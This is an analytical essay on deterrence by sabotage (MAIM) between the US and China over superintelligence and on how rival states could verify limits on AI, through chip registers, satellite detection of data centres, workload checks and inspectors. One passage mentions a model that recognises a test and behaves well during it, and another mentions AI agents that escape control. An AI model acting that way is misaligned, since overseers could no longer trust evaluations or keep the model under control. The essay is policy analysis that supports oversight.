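A government that believed its rival was about to build superintelligence could race, negotiate or try to stop the project by force. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security under President Obama, has urged Washington to plan for the use of force, up to strikes on Chinese data centres. Stokes considers strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*.

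Others hope that the threat of such attacks could prevent a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state trying to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished, and that the prospect could deter it from trying. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that Washington might threaten cyberattacks if China came close to superintelligence, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might do the same if America did.

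The proposal predicts that powerful states will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone plans it. It recommends that they make this standoff safer by discussing limits, letting each other see their projects and not protecting those projects too heavily.

### What the threat needs in order to work

Deterrence by sabotage depends on four conditions. The rival must notice the project in time, and both sides must roughly agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. The rival must also be able to stop the project or delay it long enough to matter. Finally, the target must back down rather than retaliate.

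Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that deterrence by the threat of sabotage is achievable because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily, and most AI companies' security is too weak to keep out foreign spies. They propose fully autonomous AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion", as the activity most worth deterring. They want states to respond in steps, from covert interference to open attacks, so that the target has several chances to back down.

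Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough odds on the argument, assuming that America leads:

1. There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone has superintelligence.
2. If so, there is a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
3. If it does, there is a 60% chance that America will back down rather than risk a world war.

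Multiplying these figures gives about a 25% chance that the threat works as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. They also imply a 17% chance that China does serious damage and America refuses to back down, in which case America might retaliate or carry on in better-protected facilities. The odds are one researcher's judgement, and the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects America to fight.

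### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can devastate the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither attacks. Under MAIM, a state sabotages its rival's AI project before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and offer American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a closer parallel. They add that the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back.

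Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and find that AI lacks most of them. The main differences are these:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a rival's research has gone too far |
| What the response must do | Devastate the attacker | Stop or delay a project |
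| Chance of success | Very high | Unknown, and the owner can rebuild |
| What both sides must preserve | Weapons that survive an attack | Projects that remain open to attack |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses part of the contrast as a formula. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

(I + (1 − p) × D) / p,

where I is the cost of the strike, D is the damage from retaliation, and p is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal. If I is small enough to ignore and p is 50%, the prize must be larger than D. If p is 10%, it must be more than nine times D. States with well-protected weapons can therefore afford to wait. In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting is dangerous, because the first state to build AGI that obeys it dominates everyone else and the loser has no way to retaliate.

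That assumption may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, a state that falls behind in AI keeps its nuclear deterrent, its most important protection, and has less reason to attack its rival's data centres.

In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and get away with it. MAIM requires both sides to keep that ability. This is a serious objection, because a state that can disable its rival's AI in self-defence can also do so to get ahead.

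### Incentives for the leader and the laggard

In the basic race model, a follower can stop the leader from winning only by cutting back on its own safety measures. Sabotage gives it another way, so it has less need to take risks with its own AI. The leader also gains less from sprinting if rivals are likely to interrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, notes that mutual deterrence slows both sides down instead of speeding them up as a race does.

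But a leader can try to escape the threat. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which America protects its data centres, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protection on this scale would take so much time and money that the leader would become less competitive. That may discourage a company with a three-month lead more than a government that expects the contest to last for years.

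A state that trails in AI has more reason to attack if it doesn't expect to catch up or to steal the leader's model. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI. A third country could therefore cause an understanding between Washington and Beijing to fail.

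For people who want MAIM to work, Delaney suggests building data centres far from cities and military bases, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. He also suggests that companies stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and interfere without using missiles. Building at remote sites would cost little, but weaker security would also help thieves.

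It would also reverse what America is doing, since the White House and Anthropic both favour tighter security. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival confirms its belligerent intentions if it hardens its project while refusing transparency and negotiation. But a company worried only about theft might do the same, which creates another security dilemma.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. An attacker might see a strike on an American-owned site in another country as less provocative than one on American soil. The host country would then face some of the danger of an AI race it has little control over.

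### Crossing a line by degrees

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI wants an international halt to superintelligence development, so he shares the proposal's goal of stopping a race. He finds the red line to be the main weakness, because developers can automate research gradually, without any single step that seems to justify an attack. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, but a foreign government can't infer from that whether people still direct the research.

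Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still work. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid with one. This is a fair point about threats, but everyone can see a blackout, while a rival may not notice when human researchers have all stopped making the decisions.

The two sides also disagree about how quickly fully automated research could produce superintelligence. Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Even at that pace, a line drawn at full automation leaves little room for error. Abecassis would draw it much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which are easier to watch, but this would delay many of AI's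 benefits.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state needs good information before it can make a credible threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can begin with espionage and add inspections later, which is plausible if the early spying is good enough to prevent mistakes.

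### Whether sabotage could stop a project

Even a successful attack may only delay a project. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the AI war games he has seen, America and China often sabotage each other, which slows progress but doesn't stop it. These games are weak evidence, since their designers decide how well sabotage works.

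The threat of a delay may not deter anyone. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr pointed out in 2025 that a state that gives up its project loses much the same thing as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat should apply only to especially risky work, such as automated research. A state that avoids this work can then keep its data centres and ordinary AI, which gives it something to lose. This answer is good in principle, but it depends on whether rivals can tell the two kinds of work apart.

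Attacks strong enough to stop a project are also more likely to start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine America or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, but they think either might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

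### An example with uncertain intelligence

Suppose China thinks there is a 10% chance that an American company has begun fully automated AI research. China's spies then learn that the company has cut service to customers and moved most of its chips to internal work. Assume that 80% of companies that had begun such research would show these signs, and so would 20% of those that hadn't, perhaps because they were training an ordinary new model. All these numbers are invented.

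Out of 1,000 such companies, 100 would have crossed the line, and 80 of those would show the signs. Of the other 900, 180 would show them too. The chance that this company has crossed the line is therefore 80 out of 260, or about 31%. If China attacked on this evidence, it would hit a project that had not crossed the line more than two times out of three.

Attacking could still seem rational. Suppose a project that has crossed the line has a 50% chance of ending in American domination or a loss of control, and sabotage would halve that danger. The risk of disaster would be about 15% if China waited and about 8% if it attacked, but an attack might start a war. If Chinese leaders considered a major war equally disastrous, attacking would be safer only if the chance of war were below about 8%. No government can estimate that chance so precisely in a crisis.

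The American company also has to decide whether to cross the line. If China attacked whenever it saw these signs, it would hit 80% of the companies that crossed the line and 20% of those that didn't. The closer those two figures are, the less a company reduces its risk of attack by not crossing.

An inspection could change China's decision. If it gave the right answer 95% of the time, a clean result would cut the probability from 31% to about 2%, and a bad result would raise it to about 89%. But China can wait for an inspection only if automated research takes months to produce superintelligence. If it takes weeks, the company could have superintelligence while the two governments were still arguing about access.

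### A reason to negotiate

Mazarr wants America and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each prepares its society to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents. He would also protect and disperse data centres, the opposite of what MAIM requires. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Greater resilience would lower the risk of a mistaken attack, but it would give a rival no way to stop a careless developer from losing control of its AI. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, and his plan would be much less appealing if recursive self-improvement is fast.

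*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a country leading in AI could reassure its rivals, for example by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its models follow. Delaney thinks this might help a little but doubts that any promise could bind a country after it had gained overwhelming power.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is unlikely to be stable on its own. The threat of sabotage is credible enough that the leading state should worry about it, but too unreliable to stop a determined one, and mistakes could be disastrous. Both sides would be safer if they agreed on a limit and had a way to verify compliance. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further, arguing that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

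Neither Washington nor Beijing yet seems to expect a sudden, decisive defeat in AI, which makes both an attack and a far-reaching agreement less likely. The newsletter Import AI concludes from Burdette and Demelash's RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that leaders who understand how powerful AI could become may be more willing to attack a rival's project. The two governments would therefore do better to start negotiating before either believes that the other is about to win.

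## How two rival states could verify limits on AI

An agreement to limit AI protects a country only if the country can catch a rival cheating early enough to do something about it. As a condition:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state that breaks the agreement would need to reach the forbidden capability. Suppose a secret training run takes 100 days. If the other side needs 60 days to detect it and 60 more to respond, the run finishes 20 days before the response is complete.

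Responding to a violation may be harder than detecting it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that nuclear inspectors mainly refer apparent violations to the UN Security Council. China and the United States can each veto the council's decisions, so each would have to respond to the other's cheating on its own, by resuming its own development, cutting off chips or, at worst, sabotage. A country that has kept its data centres and research teams intact can resume quickly, but if its rival has done the same, the breakout time is shorter for both.

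In the earlier example of two countries deciding whether to pause, each had to be 44% to 71% confident, but not certain, that the other would stop, depending on how much it feared losing. Verification would have to maintain that level of confidence for years, even though the rival would have strong reasons to hide what it was doing.

### What arms control achieved

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a huge secret programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian medical work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who suspected the truth could not prove it. Western governments took about 15 years to learn how large the programme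 was, and they did so only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

Nuclear inspections did better, but mainly where inspectors were allowed to look. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the nuclear material that countries declare. Iraq passed those checks in the 1980s while secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at a complex that inspectors regularly visited. The programme came to light after the Gulf War of 1991, and many countries later gave the agency wider rights to search for undeclared activity. In North Korea in 1992, inspectors' samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but other governments never found a response that worked, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

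The closest precedent between two superpowers is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. Each side also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) cites such inspections and argues that rivals who let each other count warheads could also let each other read the work logs of AI companies.

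This is good evidence that hostile governments will sometimes admit inspectors. It is weaker evidence of how well inspections of AI chips would work, because a chip, unlike a missile, can switch from permitted to forbidden work in seconds once the inspector leaves. Biopreparat's laboratories posed a similar problem, since much of the equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons.

Inspection regimes also differ greatly in strength. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament, scores 31 arms control agreements on six features, including how much inspectors may see, whether they are independent of the parties, and whether visits happen automatically or only on request. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to settle each of these. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines each of the International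 Atomic Energy Agency's methods to see which might work for AI.

### Why most plans start with chips

A verifier needs to track something that every serious violation requires and that is hard to hide. In nuclear inspections this is uranium or plutonium. For AI, most researchers have chosen chips. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a DeepMind language model, proposed that chips keep records of their work, that developers keep records of their training, and that inspectors compare the two. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) divided the options into those that need no permission from the suspected country, those that need its consent to visits, and those that need special hardware.

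*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides verification into three parts: finding the chips that already exist, tracking new ones, and checking what the monitored chips are doing. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest part, so doing two of them well is not enough.

### Counting the chips

A chip register would list every advanced AI chip with its serial number, owner and location. New chips would be the easiest to track, because auditors could compare the output of TSMC and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory with what arrives at monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. If some production escaped tracking, governments could halt it at a small number of plants.

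Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI's data, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million with more work, but something like a million might remain untraced. That remainder is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and it is very high.

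To start a register, Beijing would also have to admit to holding smuggled chips, and Washington would have to let it keep them or offer something in return. If Beijing declared smuggled chips equivalent to only 300,000 H100s, Washington could not tell whether it was lying, because the low end of Epoch AI's estimate is 290,000. Similarly, only inspections of Chinese factories could confirm how many chips Huawei has made.

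Someone also has to check that registered chips stay where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says inspectors can visit and leave cameras behind, or the chips can prove their location remotely, as the proposed American rules against smuggling would require. Remote checks are cheaper to run, but they work only if owners cannot tamper with the chips.

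### Finding hidden data centres

A satellite can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s turns about 10 megawatts of electricity into heat, so it usually needs cooling towers, even though the chips fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out.

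A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, but the result is believable because small sites don't need distinctive cooling equipment.

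Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres, which draw a high and steady load, but so do bitcoin mines, cold stores and some factories. Inspectors would also need the local power company's records, which a cheating government could falsify. A site could also stay out of those records by generating its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to check individually, but there may be 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

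All this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state disguised the cooling or put the chips inside an existing industrial complex, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s with full confidence, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They base the 10-megawatt figure on one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and other sensors.

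### How long a hidden site would need

Whether such a site could break an agreement depends on how much compute the forbidden capability requires. Suppose the agreement forbids training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Published proposals set caps from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the largest training runs passed 10²⁶ in 2025. Assume that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is about 40% of an H100's theoretical peak and a normal rate for training.

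1. The run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.
2. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 29,000 chips.
3. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, those chips draw 29 megawatts. Allowing more for cooling and other equipment brings the total to perhaps 40.

Satellites can easily find a single site with 29,000 chips. But that is only about 1.5% of China's estimated total and 0.6% of Google's, so China or the United States could divert that many without noticing a shortage elsewhere.

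A smaller site takes longer to reach a given capability, but better algorithms shorten that time. The table assumes that the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year.

| Hidden H100s | Approximate power | Run begun today | Run begun in one year | Run begun in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 107 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 96 days | 11 days |
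| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 10 days | 1 day |

The owner of the 1,000-chip site would do best to wait just under two years for better algorithms and then train for 11 months. The run would finish 2.9 years from now, instead of 7.9 if it started training now. About 50,000 chips, the number that an Nvidia audit at first could not find at Megaspeed, could do the run in 58 days.

These results depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If their efficiency doubles each year, the 1,000-chip run begun in three years would take about a year, but if it grows fivefold each year, the run would take 23 days. The higher rate is more plausible than it used to be if AI is now speeding up AI research. Newer chips also do several times the work of an H100, so a site could do the same run with fewer of them. But the hidden team would have to learn about the better algorithms, which would be harder if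 the agreement also slowed research or if companies stopped publishing it.

A cheat could also split the run among many small sites, which Scher and Thiergart expect violators to try if an agreement bans large runs. Twenty-nine sites with 1,000 chips each would be hard to see from above. Together they could finish the run in about 100 days, plus the time lost sending data to one another. The register is the better defence, because 29,000 chips would be missing from it.

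A state could instead cheat openly by expelling the inspectors. With 200,000 of its chips, a tenth of its estimated total, China could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. The United States would know immediately and could restart its own larger data centres the same day. Open cheating is therefore dangerous mainly to a country that has dismantled its own capacity or has let its rival get ahead in algorithms.

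### Checking what declared chips do

Even a complete register of chips would not show what they are computing. An inspector in a data centre can count machines, check serial numbers and confirm that a switched-off machine stays off, but cannot tell by looking whether a chip is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

Shavit's method checks training by repeating parts of it. The developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the snapshot. The inspectors later choose a few stretches of training at random. They rerun each stretch from its starting snapshot, using the declared data and code, and see whether they get the next snapshot. Repeating 1% of a run takes about 1% of its compute.

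The results may differ slightly even when no one has cheated, because chips that add numbers in a different order round them differently. A cheat could try to hide within the margin allowed for these differences. Baker and colleagues also list a harder unsolved problem, which is how to detect data and code designed to pass the test while doing something forbidden. Rerunning declared training also cannot detect training that the developer never declared.

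Inspectors need records from the chips to catch undeclared work. If the records are reliable, checking a small sample can be enough. Suppose a country has a million monitored chips and uses 29,000 of them for a forbidden run. Checking about 100 chips at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one that was involved. If the run used only 1,000 chips, they would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

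There are three ways to get such records:

- **Security features in the chip.** Many modern chips can already verify the software they start with and encrypt the data they process. Extended versions could log what the chip does. Baker and colleagues think this would eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but China would have to trust chips designed in California, and America would have to trust Huawei's. AI Frontiers reports the worry that a state could extract a chip's secret keys or flip its bits with a laser.
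- **Taps on the network cables.** Chips that train one large model together exchange a great deal of data, so a device on the cables between them could compare the traffic with the work that the owner declared. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres. The strongest ones need new hardware around the chip, and nobody has yet shown that the traffic alone proves that a cluster did only what its owner claims.
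- **Power meters and other sensors.** Inspectors could estimate how much work a data centre did from the electricity it used, then subtract the declared work. This is called compute accounting. If the estimate is accurate to within 5%, the owner of 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, enough for a 10²⁶ run in about 19 months today.

Baker and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that states could probably get around all the chip and sensor methods until engineers make substantial progress. The work has since attracted more people, and Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes a small group of engineers who are building the technology. They are still a long way from equipment that can withstand attacks by two hostile intelligence services.

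### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

AI Frontiers argues that governments need not wait for any of this. It describes "whole-lab inspection", an idea it credits to Dan Hendrycks, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could walk through the data centres, question employees and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but could not change anything. Many companies already log all this for their own purposes, so much of the work would be giving inspectors access. Anthropic and other companies have let in evaluators, which is a milder, domestic version of the same idea.

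Inspectors with this access could enforce limits that power meters cannot verify. They could check whether the jobs using the most compute are research on stronger models. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or forbid agents from starting training runs. They could also read the training tasks to see whether a developer is teaching a model medicine or hacking.

The drawback is that each side would see nearly all of the other's secrets. The country with the better algorithms would give away more, and the inspectors' reports would help their own government break out faster if the agreement collapsed. AI Frontiers argues that little would change, because employees move between companies, researchers publish, and states can steal most of the rest. Security is weak, but this argument overstates the case, because stealing some secrets is different from receiving a continuous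 supply. An agreement could reduce the exposure by keeping inspectors away from model weights and letting them take home answers but no documents.

Inspectors inside the known companies would also miss a project that the state ran somewhere else, as IAEA inspectors did in Iraq. AI Frontiers relies on the chip register to detect such a project, so its method still depends on finding the chips. It also suggests that inspectors use AI agents, possibly the company's own, to search the huge volume of records. After the break-in at Hugging Face, inspectors would have good reason to choose the agents themselves.

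Whistleblowers can report any kind of violation, including a hidden site or faked records, and a programme to protect and reward them needs no new technology. Its value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, employed tens of thousands of people, yet about 15 years passed before one of its leading scientists defected and revealed it. A hidden AI project might need only a few hundred people. Talented AI researchers have more contact with foreigners than Soviet biologists had, but a government could choose trusted staff and forbid them to travel.

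Regular interviews could expose people whose stories conflict. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it. Interviewing people abroad, with family members present, would make it easier for them to speak freely and stay abroad, so Beijing would probably refuse.

National intelligence agencies can look for violations without asking permission. They can recruit insiders, intercept messages and hack the computers of a suspected project, and inspectors can use the findings to decide where to go. But a government may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its source, which makes it harder to persuade allies that a response is justified. IFP recommends that American agencies develop their own ways of monitoring foreign compute whether or not there is an agreement.

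The methods differ greatly in what they would reveal and how soon states could use them:

| Method | Secrets it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Production records and chip register | Chip output, customers and stockpiles | Usable now for new chips, with gaps for old ones |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Few, apart from industrial electricity use | Usable now for large sites |
| Visits to data centres | Size, layout and equipment | Usable now |
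| Security features in chips | Little if they work, models and data if they fail | Partly available, but not secure against states |
| Network taps | Potentially everything that passes between chips | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| Power meters and compute accounting | How heavily a company uses its chips | Sensors are simple, the analysis is unfinished |
| Rerunning training samples | Weights, data and code, unless a jointly guarded computer does the work | Needs such a computer and better tests for fakes |
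| Inspectors inside companies | Nearly everything | Usable now if both governments agree |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees know, within agreed limits | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | The spying side's sources, if it shows its evidence | Already in use |

No single verification method is good enough, and combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. For example, an employee could still expose a state that forges its chip records. If three methods each have a 50% chance of catching a violation within the breakout time, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is 87.5%. But failures often aren't independent, because a government that controls the inspectors' route, the power company and the staff can defeat several methods together.

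### Which limits states could check

The easiest limit to check is a complete halt in large data centres. Inspectors can see that the machines are off, and satellites can detect that they are cold. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges that a ban on training would probably have to take this form today, because the tools for checking live workloads are not ready. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on. A halt now would be extremely disruptive, since the same chips serve more than a billion users.

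A less drastic agreement would let companies keep running approved models, which is called inference, but forbid them to train new ones. Inspectors would recompute a sample of a model's answers to confirm that the approved model produced them, then account for the chips' remaining capacity. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, reports growing interest in starting with this kind of verification. She considers it arguably easier than verifying a cap on training, which would require inspectors to tell permitted training runs from forbidden ones, but she warns against putting most of the effort into it.

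Her caution seems right. Running AI agents that do research is also inference, so a data centre restricted to inference could still run a million automated researchers. A developer could also have a model attempt reinforcement-learning tasks in an approved data centre and do the rest of the training on hidden chips. An inference-only rule would stop the largest conventional training runs, but it could cover recursive self-improvement only if inspectors looked at what the agents were working on.

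States might also agree to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work lists certifying such tests as one of three main goals, alongside tracking chips and ruling out large-scale training. Both sides would need to know that the model in use is the one that was tested, which the methods for checking inference could eventually show. They would also have to agree that the tests measure the danger, since a model that recognises a test and behaves well during it could pass even an honestly conducted inspection.

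Small-scale uses of a finished model are much harder to control than a large approved service. Training might take 29,000 chips for 100 days, but someone who has the weights may need only one or a few servers to run a copy. Baker and colleagues limit their six layers of verification to thousands of chips working for months, and they doubt that sensors or whistleblowers would reliably catch smaller operations. A hacking team could therefore use a dangerous model undetected. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, see severe political obstacles to checking AI in mobile weapons. An army would have to let its rival examine the software in its drones, and the army could load different software an hour later.

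Algorithmic research is the hardest to limit. Researchers can test many ideas on a few chips, and people can carry a discovery out of a company in their heads. Whole-lab inspection could restrict this work at the companies that inspectors visit, but not at every university, start-up and military institute. No one can reverse a discovery, and each one lowers the compute needed for a forbidden model. Negotiators would therefore have to keep lowering the cap, and a lower cap is easier to break in secret. A site with 1,000 H100s needs almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only 29 days to reach 10²⁴.

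Under an agreement made today, two rival states could verify a halt and the location of most chips. If they accepted intrusive inspectors, they could also verify much of what the leading companies do. They could not confidently verify a cap on training while data centres kept running and companies kept their secrets. An essay in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, similarly argues that verification is possible for AI but harder than in many other cases.

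### Preparing before there is an agreement

The two countries could do much of the engineering before they agree on any limit. IFP wants CAISI and the AI industry to form a consortium that builds prototypes, offers prizes and constructs a fully verifiable data centre. Harack and colleagues also propose a data centre that both sides can verify. Each country could help design it, inspect the parts, take apart a random selection of them, and then invite the other's experts to try to cheat. A failed test would do little harm at this stage, but a country that discovered a flaw after a treaty took effect might not report it.

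Chinese participation matters because Beijing is unlikely to trust a device that only Americans have examined. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, calls for research that both countries can trust. It divides verification into oversight by people, technical proofs and monitoring of infrastructure, and finds that some methods are more mature than others. Joint research reveals less than an inspection, because a test cluster need not contain any company's best model. It could still teach each side how to defeat the other's equipment, so the design would have to stay secure even after both sides knew how it worked.

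josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, an explainer for general readers, imagines the two governments combining these tools after a warning shot. A crisis could make intrusive inspections acceptable very quickly, but it could not produce finished hardware. Waiting also makes the job harder. If the devices take three years to build and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the run that needs 29,000 chips today will by then need about 1,100, few enough to hide in a building that looks like a supermarket from above.

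## Talks and treaties between rivals

In their agreements on AI so far, the leaders of the United States and China have promised to keep people in charge of weapons, warn each other of serious incidents, and hold talks. None of this would require monitored chips or inspectors, and neither government has accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become.

### What the two governments have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first of these promises in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement had no legal force and included no way to check compliance. Both countries probably keep to it anyway, because neither wants software to start a nuclear war. The main reason to break it would be fear that a surprise attack would kill the leadership. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system in the 1980s so that it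 could still retaliate in that case.

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no concrete results in what the two governments published afterwards. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called it remarkable that more than two years then passed without another round.

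Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to new talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington was slower to confirm the agreement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. By July, Chinese state media and commentators were attributing the American interest in talks to fear of losing the race, Asia Times reported. Each government has a reason not to propose talks if the other would treat the offer as a sign of weakness.

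Trade negotiators now coordinate the AI talks, according to press reports cited by Fudan University. They meet often, which helps the talks continue, but they may be tempted to bargain over safety as they do over tariffs.

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely. The White House text uses the term "Super Intelligence" and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text uses "AI" and "in November 2026". The White House said both leaders had agreed to the new name, but Beijing did not use it. In substance, both governments promised only to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up the channel.

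The United States and China want different things from the dialogue. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said it could produce protocols for AI agents that escape control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Beijing wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), which also reports Bessent's remarks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejects that idea and wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

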